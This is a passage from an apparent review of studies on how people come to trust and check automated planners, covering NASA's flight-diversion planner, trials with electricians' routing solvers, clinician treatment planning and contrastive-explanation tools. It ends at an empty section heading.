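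Pilots kept looking for alternatives when the risk was high. Sadler and colleagues suggest that they trusted the planner's risk estimates but not its ability to find the best airport. A simpler explanation is that they had more to gain from looking in those cases. Another airport can improve on a recommendation with a 95% chance of success by at most five percentage points, but it can improve on one with a 55% chance by up to 45. A busy pilot who doubted every recommendation equally would still do well to investigate the 55% one first.

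A wrong estimate could direct pilots' attention to the wrong place. For example, the planner might use an old weather report and display 95% for an airport that has since become covered in fog. Pilots using the value or logic display would be most likely to miss the problem, because a high probability led them to skip the weather report.

None of the scenarios included such an error, so a pilot who trusted the planner blindly would have done as well as one who had good reason to trust it. To tell the two pilots apart, the researchers would have needed to include some bad recommendations, as another team did when it gave people deliberately poor solvers for electricians' routes.

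Pilots also did not seem to fully understand the planner. In an interview afterwards, one suggested a decision method that was effectively the one it already used. Pilots also said it was important in an emergency that the airport had services and facilities for their airline, but the planner's main factors did not include this. Two experts who helped test the scenarios beforehand had asked for a way to weight the factors themselves.

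### Treating the planner as a crew member

NASA's next version gave operators this control. It was part of a wider project on human-autonomy teaming, which applies lessons from human teamwork to automation. The project was modeled on crew resource management, a set of practices for improving teamwork in the cockpit. According to *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, by Shively, Lachter and colleagues, the aviation industry developed these practices about 40 years earlier in response to accidents in which the crew was at fault.

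*A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task* (Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, 2017) sets out three principles. Transparency means giving the software's reasons in terms the operator uses. Bi-directional communication means that the operator and the software can both convey goals and reasons. An operator-directed interface lets the operator decide which tasks to hand over to the software.

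An earlier trial with five dispatchers and five pilots showed why the first two principles have to be applied together. Participants could change how much each factor counted, but one said, "I was not always sure what the tool was prioritizing," and so relied more on personal judgement. Battiste, Lachter and colleagues (2018) describe this trial in *Human-Automation Teaming*, a history of the project.

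### A table of factors and a row of sliders

In the new version, an operator first selects one of 13 "plays", such as "Medical Emergency". The play sets the planner's weights and opens a checklist that divides the work between the operator and the software. The planner then ranks several airports. A table compares them on factors such as risk, fuel, arrival time, distance, services and medical care, and sliders above it show the weights. The operator can move a slider and rerun the search.

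In Brandt and colleagues' example, the planner recommends diverting a flight with a sick passenger to Cheyenne, which has a trauma centre three nautical miles from the airport. Denver is closer to the aircraft, but its trauma centre is further from the airport. An operator who thinks an early landing matters more can increase the weight on arrival time and see whether the recommendation changes.

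Some invented scores show how this might work. Suppose Cheyenne scores 0.9 for medical care and 0.6 for arrival time, while Denver scores 0.5 and 0.8. If the planner multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results, the totals are

| Weight on medical care | Weight on arrival time | Cheyenne | Denver | Recommended airport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3.9 | 3.1 | Cheyenne |
| 1 | 2 | 2.1 | 2.1 | Tie |
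| 1 | 3 | 2.7 | 2.9 | Denver |

Denver ranks first only if arrival time has more than twice the weight of medical care. An operator who had to move the slider that far would know that the recommendation did not depend on setting the weights precisely.

But the operator could not calculate this tipping point from the screen. Brandt and colleagues had replaced the planner's internal scores with more familiar quantities, such as nautical miles. These were easier to understand but did not show how much the planner's score changed when a hospital was ten miles away instead of three, so the operator had to move the slider to find out.

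### Six people's ratings

Four dispatchers and two pilots tested this version. After about three and a half hours of training, each monitored up to 30 aircraft in two 50-minute sessions, one with the new features and one without. Each session required about six diversions.

In the comparison session, participants still had the plays and the planner's ranked recommendations, but they had no table of factors or sliders, and their checklist was on paper. Brandt and colleagues describe a window with reasoning statements in both sessions, but Strybel, Keeler and colleagues say in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming* that the comparison version had none. Either way, several features changed at once, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the sliders.

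On a nine-point scale, participants gave the weights an average of 8.33 both for how much they liked them and for how useful they were in choosing a diversion. The statement that the weights improved the planner's handling of unusual situations averaged 7.83. Participants rated the table 8.33 for liking and 7.67 for helpfulness. They liked the electronic checklist more than either, at 8.67.

All six participants preferred the version with the new features, just as people planning drone missions had preferred the interface with the most control. One participant's comment, quoted in HAT Lab's *Contingency Management with Human Autonomy Teaming* (2018), suggests that the sliders also helped with understanding. The participant could "see what the difference was" between their own decision and the computer's.

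Brandt and colleagues did not use a trust scale. The closest measures were questions about reliance and confidence after each session.

| Rating from 1 to 9 | With new features | Without | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would rely on the recommendation without hesitation | 5.67 | 5.17 | 0.41 |
| Would rely on the planner for a very hard, urgent task | 8.00 | 7.33 | 0.24 |
| Confidence in the planner's recommendations | 6.67 | 5.33 | 0.17 |
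| Confidence in own choice of diversion | 7.83 | 6.33 | 0.01 |

Only the last difference was significant. This resembles the OPS-USERS result, in which people with checkboxes became more confident in their own plans but not more satisfied with the planner's. Here, however, confidence in the planner rose by almost as much (1.34 points against 1.50), and six people may have been too few for that increase to reach significance.

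The participants were enthusiastic about the sliders but reluctant to hand over diversion decisions to the planner. One said that it still "needs some TLC to be trusted".

### More time and one popular slider

Participants took an average of 101 seconds to change a flight plan with the new features and 64 seconds without them (p = 0.026). An airliner cruising at 450 knots covers almost five nautical miles in the extra 37 seconds. Participants spent much of the added time looking at the planner's display, even when they did not use the sliders. They rated their workload lower with the new features, so the extra reading does not seem to have burdened them.

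Strybel and colleagues ask whether the extra time led to better diversions, but they did not measure this. Shively's 2017 summary of the project for a NATO working group, *Human-Autonomy Teaming in a Flight Following Task*, concludes that the data point to both potential advantages and disadvantages.

Participants used the sliders mostly when a fire broke out in a lavatory, with five of the six changing the weight on distance. Two moved sliders because of bad weather at an airport, one because of a fire in a wheel well and one because of a medical emergency.

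If five out of six professionals change the same weight in the same emergency, the preset value is probably wrong. The designers could correct it so that the next operator would not have to adjust it during an aircraft fire. Records of how people edit an objective can therefore help designers find where a planner's priorities differ from those of its users.

HAT Lab later proposed letting operators set limits on factors such as risk, delay and fuel. Depending on these limits, the software would divert an aircraft by itself, divert it unless the operator objected, offer a choice of solutions or leave the task to the operator. Operators could then decide in advance how much to rely on the planner. But automation would estimate the risk, so a planner that underestimated it would get more freedom to act.

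### The claim about trust in the cockpit

NASA and its partners then put the table, sliders and checklists on a tablet in a flight simulator. Twelve airline pilots each flew three emergencies with the new features and three without. Battiste and colleagues write in their abstract that the features "engender more trust in the automation when appropriate, and less when not".

The results in the same paper do not support this claim. Ratings of trust, workload and situation awareness were no different with the new features, although pilots clearly preferred having them.

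Calibration could have improved without changing the averages, if pilots had trusted good recommendations more and bad ones less. But the researchers varied the difficulty of the emergencies, not the quality of the planner, so they could not have detected this. The wording seems to have started as a design goal. An earlier NASA presentation to the NATO group, *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, used almost the same phrase to describe what teaming should make possible.

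According to the abstract, pilots also reported a lower workload, which is hard to reconcile with the unchanged ratings. Pilots may have remembered the new version as easier when they compared the two at the end, despite giving both similar scores after each flight.

Although the dispatchers had rated the sliders highly, five of the 12 pilots never moved one, and two did so in only one flight. In the most serious emergencies, four pilots accepted the planner's first choice with the new features, compared with six without them. The difference is too small to interpret, but there is no sign that the features made pilots more compliant.

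*Analysis of Airline Pilots Subjective Feedback to Human Autonomy Teaming* (Cover, Reichlen and colleagues, 2018) also found that pilots favoured the tools overall. One complaint was that the map did not show storms. The planner had storm data and routed the aircraft around them, so pilots sometimes wondered why it was avoiding what looked like clear air, and changing the weights would not have told them.

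### An assistant for wildfire drones

Some of the same researchers have since applied these principles to drones. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2024), Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues had ten certified drone pilots each supervise four simulated drones over a wildfire. In half of the trials, an assistant displayed a risk score from 0 to 100 and recommended an action once the score reached 50. Pilots could type "why" to see the reasons.

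Average trust was 4.55 out of 5 with the assistant and 4.33 without it, but the difference was not significant. The ratings were already close to the top of the scale, and Dulchinos and colleagues were unsure whether pilots were rating the assistant or the whole control station.

The pilots' actions changed much more. When one drone's battery began to drain too quickly, all ten pilots responded with the assistant's help, but only two did without it. If the assistant had made no difference, a split this one-sided would occur less than 1% of the time. When the weather worsened, all ten responded with the assistant and five did without it.

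The researchers had scripted the risk scores and matched the recommendations to the problem, so once again operators received no bad advice. Several pilots said they wanted to see the reasons for a recommendation without having to ask.

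## Editing electricians' routes to judge a solver

Liu and colleagues (2022) made some solvers bad on purpose, which NASA did not do in its tests of the diversion planner. One experiment let people watch a solver's progress towards a plan, and another let people edit the finished plan.

### Customers with time windows

In both experiments, participants judged plans for a company that sends electricians to customers. Each customer needs a set amount of work within a time window, such as an hour's job between 9 and 11. Every electrician starts and ends at a central depot. The solver assigns customers to electricians and orders the visits. It must respect every time window and keep the total distance as short as possible.

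This is a version of a standard problem, vehicle routing with time windows. Bräysy and Gendreau (2001), in *Route Construction and Local Search Algorithms for the Vehicle Routing Problem*, list postal deliveries, school buses and refuse collection among its applications. They write that the problem is so complex that heuristics producing good plans in limited time are of prime importance. Users of routing software therefore often receive plans that may not be the best possible.

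People can hardly judge the solver's routes by looking at them. The harder problems in the experiments had 15 customers and four electricians, which gives about a million billion ways to divide and order the visits if the time windows are ignored.

### Making a solver worse on purpose

Liu and colleagues ran a real solver on each problem for up to 30 minutes and kept the best plan it found. They then ran it again with constraints that made the plan 15% worse than the best, and a third time to make it 30% worse. If the best plan was 100 kilometres long, the other two would be about 115 and 130 kilometres.

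The researchers presented these stored plans to participants as the work of a good, a medium and a poor solver. All three appeared to take the same time, so participants could not identify the poor solver by its speed. Because the researchers knew how good each solver was, they could check whether participants trusted the better ones more.

### Watching the solver improve its plan

The first experiment had 28 participants, half of whom knew something about optimisation or vehicle routing. Each participant judged the good solver and the poor one, with and without feedback on the solver's progress. The feedback was an animation of the intermediate plans, with a line chart of their total distance. Participants rated the quality of four plans from each solver, then answered seven questions about the solver on a scale from 1 to 7, including how much they trusted it overall.

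| Number of participants who | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the poor solver more than the good one | 5 of 28 | 13 of 28 |
| Rated the poor solver's plans at least as highly | 2 of 28 | 6 of 28 |

Feedback raised trust in the poor solver (p = 0.0002) but not in the good one (p = 0.89), whose ratings were already high and may have had little room to increase. With feedback, participants rated the two solvers almost identically, and 13 preferred the poor one, close to the 14 expected if they had chosen at random. Participants in the half that knew more about optimisation or routing were about as likely as the others to prefer the poor solver, making up six of the 13.

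Together, the two rows of the table show that at least seven people trusted the poor solver more even though they had rated its plans lower. They seem to have based their trust partly on the process they had watched. The feedback followed Lee and See's advice to reveal intermediate results in a form that operators can understand.

Participants also felt they understood both solvers better with feedback, but nobody tested whether they did. They said they understood the good solver better than the poor one, although the same software had produced both sets of plans. Liu and colleagues suspect the good plans looked tidier because fewer of their routes overlapped.

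### Why a falling cost curve misleads

The solver in the experiment reported a new plan only when it beat the best one so far. The documentation for MiniZinc, the modelling software the researchers used, calls such plans "intermediate solutions of increasing quality". A chart of these plans can only go down, even if the solver stops far from the best possible plan.

Suppose two solvers both start with a plan of 180 kilometres. One stops at 100, which is the best possible, and the other at 130. Both charts show steady progress, so someone who doesn't know that 100 is achievable can't tell that the second plan is 30 kilometres longer than necessary. A steeper curve isn't a reliable sign of quality either, because a solver can produce one by starting from a terrible plan.

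The chart in the experiment gave participants even less information. In pilot tests, people had quickly judged solvers by the slope of their curves, so Liu and colleagues rescaled the vertical axis to make the curves look similar for every solver and problem, with the drop filling about a third of the range. The total distance still appeared as a number, but participants had nothing to compare it with. A line marking a lower bound on the distance would have been more useful, although a solver cannot always calculate a bound close to the shortest possible distance.

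Of the 28 participants, 21 found the chart useful. One called the constant decrease "always a good sign", and another took it as proof that the solver was working properly. Participants did not study the chart for long. Of the 24 people with eye-tracking data, only 18 looked at it for more than four seconds per problem on average, while people spent nearly 100 seconds on each plan. The chart and the animation always appeared together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects on the misplaced trust.

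### Letting people change the plan

The second experiment had 30 participants in three groups of ten. Each group judged the good, medium and poor solvers, seeing six plans from each solver with up to five minutes per plan. This time, no participants saw the intermediate plans.

One group could only inspect the plans. Another could edit them by dragging a customer to a different place in a route or to a different electrician. After each change, a new bar showed the plan's total distance. The bar was red if the plan broke a constraint, and clicking an earlier bar restored that version. The last group could also press a re-optimise button, which put one electrician's customers in the best possible order but never moved customers between electricians.

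All three groups trusted the poor solver least. The medium solver was harder to recognise.

| Difference in trust | No editing | Manual editing | Editing with button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good and medium solvers | p = 0.64 | p = 0.018 | p < 0.001 |
| Medium and poor solvers | p = 0.003 | p < 0.001 | p = 0.001 |
| Good and poor solvers | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 |

Without editing, five of the ten participants trusted the medium solver more than the good one, while none did with the editing button. If the interface made no difference, a split this one-sided would occur about 3% of the time.

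People who could edit the routes trusted the good solver more than people who could not (p = 0.040) and trusted the medium solver less (p = 0.048). Averaging over all three solvers hid these differences, and overall trust did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.30).

The evidence for manual editing is weaker. People who could edit manually trusted the good solver more than the medium one, but their trust in each solver did not differ significantly from that of people who could not edit.

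### How often participants found a better plan

The table shows how many of each solver's six plans participants improved on average.

| Solver | Manual editing | Editing with button |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0 | One plan in the whole group |
| Medium | 2.4 | 3 |
| Poor | 3.6 | 5 |

The single improvement to a good plan shortened it by 3.8%, so even 30 minutes of solving had not always found the best plan. With the button, participants shortened the medium solver's plans by 7.7% and the poor solver's by 10.5%. Cutting 10.5% from a 130-kilometre plan leaves about 116 kilometres, which is roughly the length of a plan from the medium solver. Participants could often tell that a plan was poor without finding one close to the best.

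Pressing the button produced only 0.7 of the three improvements to medium plans and two of the five to poor ones. Participants found the rest by dragging customers. But the button was grey when reordering a route could not help and lit up when it could. When it was lit, participants could tell that a shorter plan existed before they pressed it or changed anything.

Some of this group's better calibration may therefore have come from a display rather than from editing. Liu and colleagues could have separated the two effects by giving another group a button that always looked the same.

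Non-experts who edited plans took longer than those who only inspected them. Experts spent about the same time in all three groups, perhaps because they examined plans carefully even when they could not change them.

### What a failed edit tells the user

Participants said they began by doubting a plan, tried to find a better one, and trusted the solver more when they could not. "Verifying makes you confident," one of them said. "Confidence leads to trust."

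Some simple arithmetic shows how much a failure should count. Suppose someone thinks a solver is equally likely to be good or medium. They can never improve a good solver's plan, but they can improve a share s of a medium solver's plans. If they have tried n plans and failed every time, the probability that the solver is good is

1 ÷ (1 + (1 − s)ⁿ)

assuming that the result for one plan does not affect the next. The first two rows below use the average success rates from the experiment, and the last describes an imaginary person who rarely spots an improvement.

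| Share of medium plans the person can improve | After 1 failure | After 3 failures | After 6 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (editing with button) | 67% | 89% | 98% |
| 0.4 (manual editing) | 63% | 82% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 58% | 65% |

A skilled user learns a lot from six failed attempts to improve the solver's plans. An unskilled user, in the bottom row, learns very little from them, but may feel that they have checked the solver thoroughly and could then easily trust it too much. Success is much more informative than failure because, under these assumptions, improving even one plan would prove that the solver was not the good one.

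### A plan that no single edit improves

Even a careful user can get stuck on a bad plan. Suppose customers A and B live 10 kilometres east of the depot, and C and D live 10 kilometres west of it. Every job takes three hours, so each electrician has time for one morning job and one afternoon job. A and C need their jobs done in the morning, and B and D in the afternoon.

| Plan | Electrician 1 | Electrician 2 | Total distance |
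|---|---|---|---|
| Solver's plan | A, then D | C, then B | 80 km |
| Better plan | A, then B | C, then D | 40 km |

In the solver's plan, each electrician drives 10 kilometres out, 20 across to the other side and 10 back. No single edit improves it. Moving a customer to the other electrician would give that electrician two jobs at the same time of day, and reversing a route would break both time windows. The re-optimise button would stay grey, because the stops on each route are already in the only possible order.

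To halve the distance, the user has to swap B and D, which takes two drags. The first drag makes the plan invalid and turns the bar red, so a user who undoes every invalid change will wrongly conclude that the plan cannot be improved.

With four customers, a user would probably notice the problem from the long drives across the map. A plan for 15 customers and four electricians allows about 250 different single edits. These produce only a tiny sample of the possible plans, yet even trying them all in five minutes would be hard.

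Whether a user gets stuck also depends on which edits the software offers. Hougardy, Zaiser and Zhong (2019), in *The Approximation Ratio of the 2-Opt Heuristic*, analyse an edit that removes two legs of a single vehicle's tour and reconnects the pieces another way. They prove that even when no such edit would shorten a tour of n stops, it can be up to √(n/2) times as long as the shortest one, or twice as long for eight stops.

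Their worst case for eight stops can be pictured as four buildings at the corners of a city block, with two customers in each. Each side of the block is one kilometre long, and vehicles must follow the streets. The shortest tour serves both customers in a building before moving on, and covers four kilometres. A tour that visits the buildings in the order A, B, A, D, C, B, C, D and then returns to A covers eight kilometres, and no exchange of two legs shortens it.

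But dragging the first customer in building B next to the second cuts the tour to six kilometres at once, so offering several kinds of edit makes the check more reliable. Such extreme cases are also unusual. Hougardy and colleagues cite experiments in which exchanging pairs of legs produced good tours for realistic problems.

### When the check works

Liu and colleagues expect this method to work when users understand the problem and the objective is well defined. Their participants had a single goal, so a shorter plan that met every time window was always better. Real routing usually has several goals. In the problem Bräysy and Gendreau describe, planners try to reduce the number of vehicles, the travel time and the distance. If an edit saves five kilometres but adds 20 minutes, the user has to decide whether the plan has improved.

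The operators of OPS-USERS were less able to check its plans, because they had several goals to balance and could not move a task from one vehicle to another. They therefore had to judge many of the planner's choices by appearance, and some lost trust when plans looked illogical.

The method also depends on the displayed cost being correct. The poor solver searched badly but measured its routes accurately, whereas in PATH's faulty trials the cost formula itself was wrong. If users can't beat a plan, that suggests the solver searched well, but its formula may still omit something that matters, such as the potholes on the dispatcher's route.

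In *Supporting the Problem-Solving Loop*, Liu, Dwyer and colleagues (2020) tested a later routing tool on ten people with no background in computer science or optimisation. They started with plans for three trucks and 12 customers that were 30% worse than the best plan. Working by hand for up to five minutes, eight found a better plan, but none found the best one. All ten found it once they could have the solver rework the whole plan.

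In another task, one of the trucks broke down partway through the day. Participants had no constraint that would take it out of service, so the solver tended to assign customers back to it. Nine of the ten participants still produced a valid plan, either by alternating between their own edits and the solver's or by working entirely by hand. Only the participants could account for the breakdown, which the solver's model left out, although the solver was much better at searching. Liu and colleagues did not measure trust, so the study cannot show whether the solver's mistakes affected people's opinion of it.

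### Limits of the two trust experiments

Participants in the trust experiments lost nothing if they trusted a bad plan, so Liu and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to work where mistakes have serious consequences. They also note that the groups were small, that the experiments used only one type of problem, and that participants assessed their own expertise.

The researchers measured trust with ratings and did not record how much participants relied on the solver. A follow-up study could let participants accept a plan without checking it, or pay for a second opinion, to see whether their choices match their ratings.

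The solvers were also unusually consistent. The poor one was always about 30% worse than the best, so a few edits were good evidence of the quality of later plans. A real planner might produce excellent plans for months and then fail badly on a day with unusual time windows, and testing last week's plans would reveal little about that day. Participants also judged several solvers one after another, whereas most operators have only one planner and nothing to compare it with.

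Liu and colleagues conclude that people who could edit routes had the right level of trust in each solver, but their results show only that these people ranked the solvers correctly. A ranking doesn't establish whether a solver that is 15% worse than the best deserves a trust rating of 3 or 5 out of 7. A firm could still benefit from using that solver if dispatchers working by hand would do no better.

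Neither experiment let the same person both watch the solver's progress and edit the result, so it is unclear whether editing would correct the false confidence that a falling curve creates. Showing intermediate solutions made calibration worse in the first experiment, although *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction* (2025) mentions it, along with trial and error, as a way to foster calibrated trust.

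### Clinicians who warmed to a treatment but not to the solver

Before the routing experiments, some of the same researchers had studied trust among experts with much more at stake. In *Understanding the Relationship between Interactive Optimisation and Visual Analytics*, Liu, Dwyer and colleagues worked with clinicians who plan brachytherapy, a treatment in which surgeons implant radioactive seeds in or near a tumour. The clinicians normally treated the whole prostate, but the new software planned focal therapy, which concentrates the radiation on the areas most likely to contain tumour cells.

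Seven clinicians took part in the main session, and the researchers also counted the answers of a co-author, an oncologist who had tested the procedure. Participants planned a treatment by hand, then evaluated an automatic plan and improved it by adding, removing or moving seeds. They also evaluated a second automatic plan with a higher predicted chance of controlling the tumour. At the start and end, they said which treatment they preferred and ranked manual, interactive and fully automatic planning by how much they trusted each.

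Five of the eight preferred whole-gland therapy at the start. By the end, three of them had switched to focal therapy or a combination of the two. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of growing trust in focal therapy, although they had asked about preference, not trust. Editing may not have caused the switches, since one person who switched credited the software's new information about tumour cells.

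Participants' trust did not shift towards the solver. Four people trusted interactive planning most throughout. The other four ended up trusting manual planning most, including three who had trusted no method at the start. All eight ranked fully automatic planning last for trust. "Optimisation is like a black-box and I don't trust any black-box," one said. Yet the participants had ranked the second automatic plan about as highly as the plans they had made or improved themselves.

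The conditions that let users judge a solver by trying and failing to improve its plans were largely missing. Clinicians had to balance a higher dose to the tumour against damage to the urethra and rectum, and many were unsure what an acceptable focal plan looked like. They also cared about things the solver did not account for. In an earlier session on whole-gland therapy, they had criticised automatic plans for placing seeds asymmetrically, partly because surgeons find symmetrical plans easier to remember. The researchers had to change the solver to produce more symmetrical plans.

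The software let clinicians lock the seeds they were happy with and have the solver rearrange the rest, but nobody used this feature in the focal therapy session. The clinicians corrected the solver's plans by hand and never saw how it would respond to their changes.

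## Planners that calculate trade-offs and conflicts for the user

With PATH and OPS-USERS, users had to think of each what-if query themselves. Other planners run such tests automatically and report the results, so users can see the main trade-offs without searching for them.

### An alternative and its price

*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) describes a robot that delivers packages in an office building. The robot's objectives are to keep the trip short, avoid collisions and stay out of private areas. Its planner combines these objectives in a weighted sum, but the person who orders a delivery doesn't know the weights.

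The software shows the chosen route alongside alternatives that the planner rejected. In an example from *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making* (Garlan, 2021), a robot's chosen route takes five minutes, has 0.2 expected collisions and is somewhat intrusive. Another route would take four minutes, but it would double the expected collisions to 0.4 and be very intrusive. According to the explanation, saving a minute is not worth the extra collisions and intrusion. A user in a hurry can disagree, because they now know how much the faster route would increase both.

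To find the faster route, the planner solves the problem again with travel time limited to less than five minutes and the weight on time reduced to almost nothing. The limit forces the new route to be faster, and the low weight makes the planner choose the faster route that worsens the other objectives least. The planner then does the same for collisions and for intrusiveness. If no route can improve one of these objectives, the planner reports in its explanation that the current value is already the best possible.

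The cap has to be low enough to produce a real contrast. Suppose the planner gives a plan 1 penalty point per minute and 10 per expected collision, and ignores intrusiveness.

| Route | Minutes | Expected collisions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 5.0 | 0.20 | 7.0 |
| East | 4.9 | 0.22 | 7.1 |
| South | 4.0 | 0.40 | 8.0 |

The planner recommends the north route. If travel time is capped at 4.95 minutes, the alternative is the east route, which is so similar to the north route that the user learns almost nothing from it. If the cap is 4.5 minutes, the alternative is the south route. Sukkerd and colleagues suggest asking the planner for a substantial improvement but letting it fall short at a penalty. They leave open how large the improvement should be.

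A planner that sets a limit on one goal can also find compromises that a weighted sum misses. If three plans score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two goals, no weights would select the third. But if the planner starts from the first plan and requires at least 0.3 on the second goal, it will choose the third plan, because that plan scores 0.45 on the first goal and the only other plan that meets the requirement scores 0.

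### Checking whether the robot has the right priorities

Sukkerd and colleagues tested these explanations on 99 people recruited online. Each participant received a list of prices, such as one dollar per second of travel time, and judged whether the robot's route was the best available at those prices. It was in half of the scenarios, but in the rest the planner had used different weights and a better route existed.

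Everyone saw the route and its predicted time, collisions and intrusiveness. About half of the participants also saw one to three alternatives with explanations. Their odds of answering correctly were 3.8 times as high as those of the other participants (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). The paper describes them as 3.8 times more likely to be correct, but a ratio of odds overstates the difference in accuracy. The regression results imply roughly these rates of correct answers for a typical participant:

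| Robot's route | Without alternatives | With alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the participant | 68% | 89% |
| Not the best | 44% | 75% |

When the robot had the wrong priorities, people who were not shown alternatives did slightly worse than a coin toss. Garlan reports that they tended to agree with the robot and calls this potential over-trust. They were no less confident in these cases. Seeing alternatives raised confidence by an average of 0.42 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

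The study measured understanding by checking whether people judged the routes correctly. It did not measure trust, but it came closer to testing calibration than NASA's experiments did, because half of the routes were wrong for the person judging them. Participants who saw alternatives were better at recognising both good and bad routes.

However, they could have done this with arithmetic alone. They had exact prices and could use a calculator, so they only had to work out the cost of each route on the screen and check whether the robot's was the lowest. The explanation of why the planner rejected the alternatives may have added nothing. A third group that saw the alternatives without the reasons would have shown whether the explanation helped.

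People ordering a delivery also rarely know what dollar value to put on a collision. As with PATH's what-if queries, the alternatives are only as accurate as the planner's predictions.

### Which goals get in each other's way

Users sometimes have more goals than their time or fuel allows, and they may not know how much each goal matters until they see what they would have to give up for it. Goal-conflict analysis helps them choose without setting weights. The software lists every minimal conflict, a set of goals that no plan can achieve together but that becomes achievable if the user drops any one of them.

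Suppose a rover has 8 units of energy. Goal A costs 5 units, and goals B and C cost 4 each.

| Goals | Energy needed | Possible with 8 units | Possible with 9 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 9 | No | Yes |
| A and C | 9 | No | Yes |
| B and C | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| A, B and C | 13 | No | No |

With 8 units, the minimal conflicts are A with B and A with C. The software doesn't list all three goals as a conflict because that set contains these smaller conflicts. If the plan achieves B and C and the user asks why it leaves out A, the answer is that A conflicts with each of them, so the user would have to give up both to get A.

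One more unit of energy removes both conflicts. The rover can then achieve any two goals but not all three, so the only minimal conflict is the full set. The user can have A by giving up either B or C. A user who learns this might look for a way to save one unit elsewhere. Saving two, three or four units would not help further, because the rover needs 13 units to achieve all three goals.

*Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) describes a web tool for this kind of analysis. Users choose which goals the plan must achieve, look at the resulting plan, ask why it leaves out other goals and then choose again. A goal can also concern how the plan works, such as using the same truck for two packages. But users cannot change the starting conditions. In the tool's delivery example, these include the trucks' fuel, so users cannot find out how much an extra unit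 of fuel would help.

The number of conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of goals. But in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, Eifler and colleagues found that calculating all of them was reasonably feasible on adapted benchmark problems, and that answering a single question was much easier.

### Better plans in two tasks out of three

In *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2022) tested whether knowing about conflicts leads to better plans. The three tasks were organising a family's afternoon, delivering packages with limited fuel and running a Mars rover. For each task they collected results from 100 people, half of whom could ask questions about conflicts.

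Each goal was worth a fixed number of points, and participants earned a bonus of up to £2.50 for a high total. The planner did not use these points, although software that knew them could have found the best total by itself. Eifler, Brandao and colleagues explain this choice in *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, an earlier account with 40 people per task. They wanted to imitate experts whose preferences nobody has written down as a formula.

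People who could ask questions had higher average totals in all three tasks. The table shows the p-value for the difference at three points in time.

| Task | Minimal conflicts | After 9 minutes | After 18 minutes | After 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family afternoon | 25 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Deliveries | 37 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mars rover | 102 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

In the rover task, people without explanations caught up with those who had them. Eifler and colleagues think experience with the tool mattered more in this task, which had the most conflicts. Among people who had already done another task, those with explanations had a clearer lead, but it was still not statistically significant (p = 0.40 after 30 minutes).

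Participants rated the explanations about 6 out of 7 for helpfulness in every task, including the rover task, where any benefit was too small to detect. People evidently can't always tell whether an explanation has improved their decisions.

The comparison may also be biased in favour of the explanations. Eifler and colleagues excluded people who had access to explanations but never asked a question, and could not apply the same filter to the group without explanations. People who ignore an optional tool may put less effort into the whole task, so excluding them could raise the average of the group with explanations even if the explanations did not help.

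The study measured task success, satisfaction and perceived helpfulness, but not trust. Eifler and colleagues reasonably take the higher totals as a sign of better understanding, although they did not test understanding separately.

Some participants who received no explanations wanted to know the rules of the task, such as whether one truck could leave a package for another to collect. A list of conflicts shows which goals clash but not why, so it would not have answered their questions.

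### Answering "why not?" by replanning

A user may also question a single step, for example by asking "why not do X first?" The software can treat this as a what-if query by adding "do X first" as a constraint and planning again to calculate what would happen. If the quantity being minimized is c in the original plan and c′ in the new one, doing X first increases it by c′ − c.

*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, by Krarup and colleagues, illustrates the method with two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, that have to move two pallets. In the original plan, Jerry moves both pallets and the job takes 20.003 units of time. But Tom reaches the second pallet's shelf early, so a user might ask why Tom doesn't load that pallet.

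To answer, the software adds a new fact to the planner's model that becomes true only when Tom loads that pallet, and makes this fact one of the goals. The same planner can then solve the changed problem. The new plan takes 23.502 units, so using Tom would take about 3.5 units longer.

Krarup and colleagues based the method on 168 questions that 15 people asked about plans. The most common type, with 75 questions, was about why the plan included a particular action. To answer these, the software forbids the action and replans. Another ten were about the order of two actions.

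The planner can satisfy a constraint without giving a useful answer. When a user asks why Tom did not set up shelf 4, the new plan has Tom set up the shelf, which no one uses, and then carry on as before. Fox and colleagues described a similar problem, in which a planner carries out the operator's action and then undoes it. Krarup and colleagues offer a stricter constraint that tracks the action's effects through later steps and requires the action to contribute to a goal.

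Adding a constraint sometimes leads a planner to a better plan, because planners have limited time and don't always find the best plan on the first attempt. Krarup and colleagues generated 840 constrained problems automatically, and in one of them the constraint shortened a plan from about 256 units of time to 171. A "why not?" question can thus reveal that a plan was poor, as a successful edit did with the electricians' routes. But in 86 of the 840 cases the planner found no plan within the time limit. A user who gets this result can't tell whether their suggestion is impossible or the planner just needed longer.

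Krarup and colleagues also tested the tool on 20 people. All of them could ask questions and see the new plan next to the original. For half of them, the software also highlighted the differences and the costs. This group gave the explanations a median satisfaction rating of 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for the others. The experiment shows the value of the highlighting, but it can't show whether asking "why not?" helped, because everyone could do that.

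Participants rated how well they felt they understood the plan, but the researchers did not measure their actual understanding, task success or trust in the planner. One participant wanted to see "the logic behind the reason that a specific action has been decided". Replanning shows the trade-offs of an alternative but leaves the user to work out why.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) measured people's trust in agents that choose actions based on beliefs and goals stored in their software. Winikoff found some evidence that people trusted an agent more when it answered "why X instead of Y?" than when it only explained X. But giving explanations at all had no clear benefit, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none. The answers that compared two actions were also much shorter, which may be part of their appeal.

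### Asking in ordinary language

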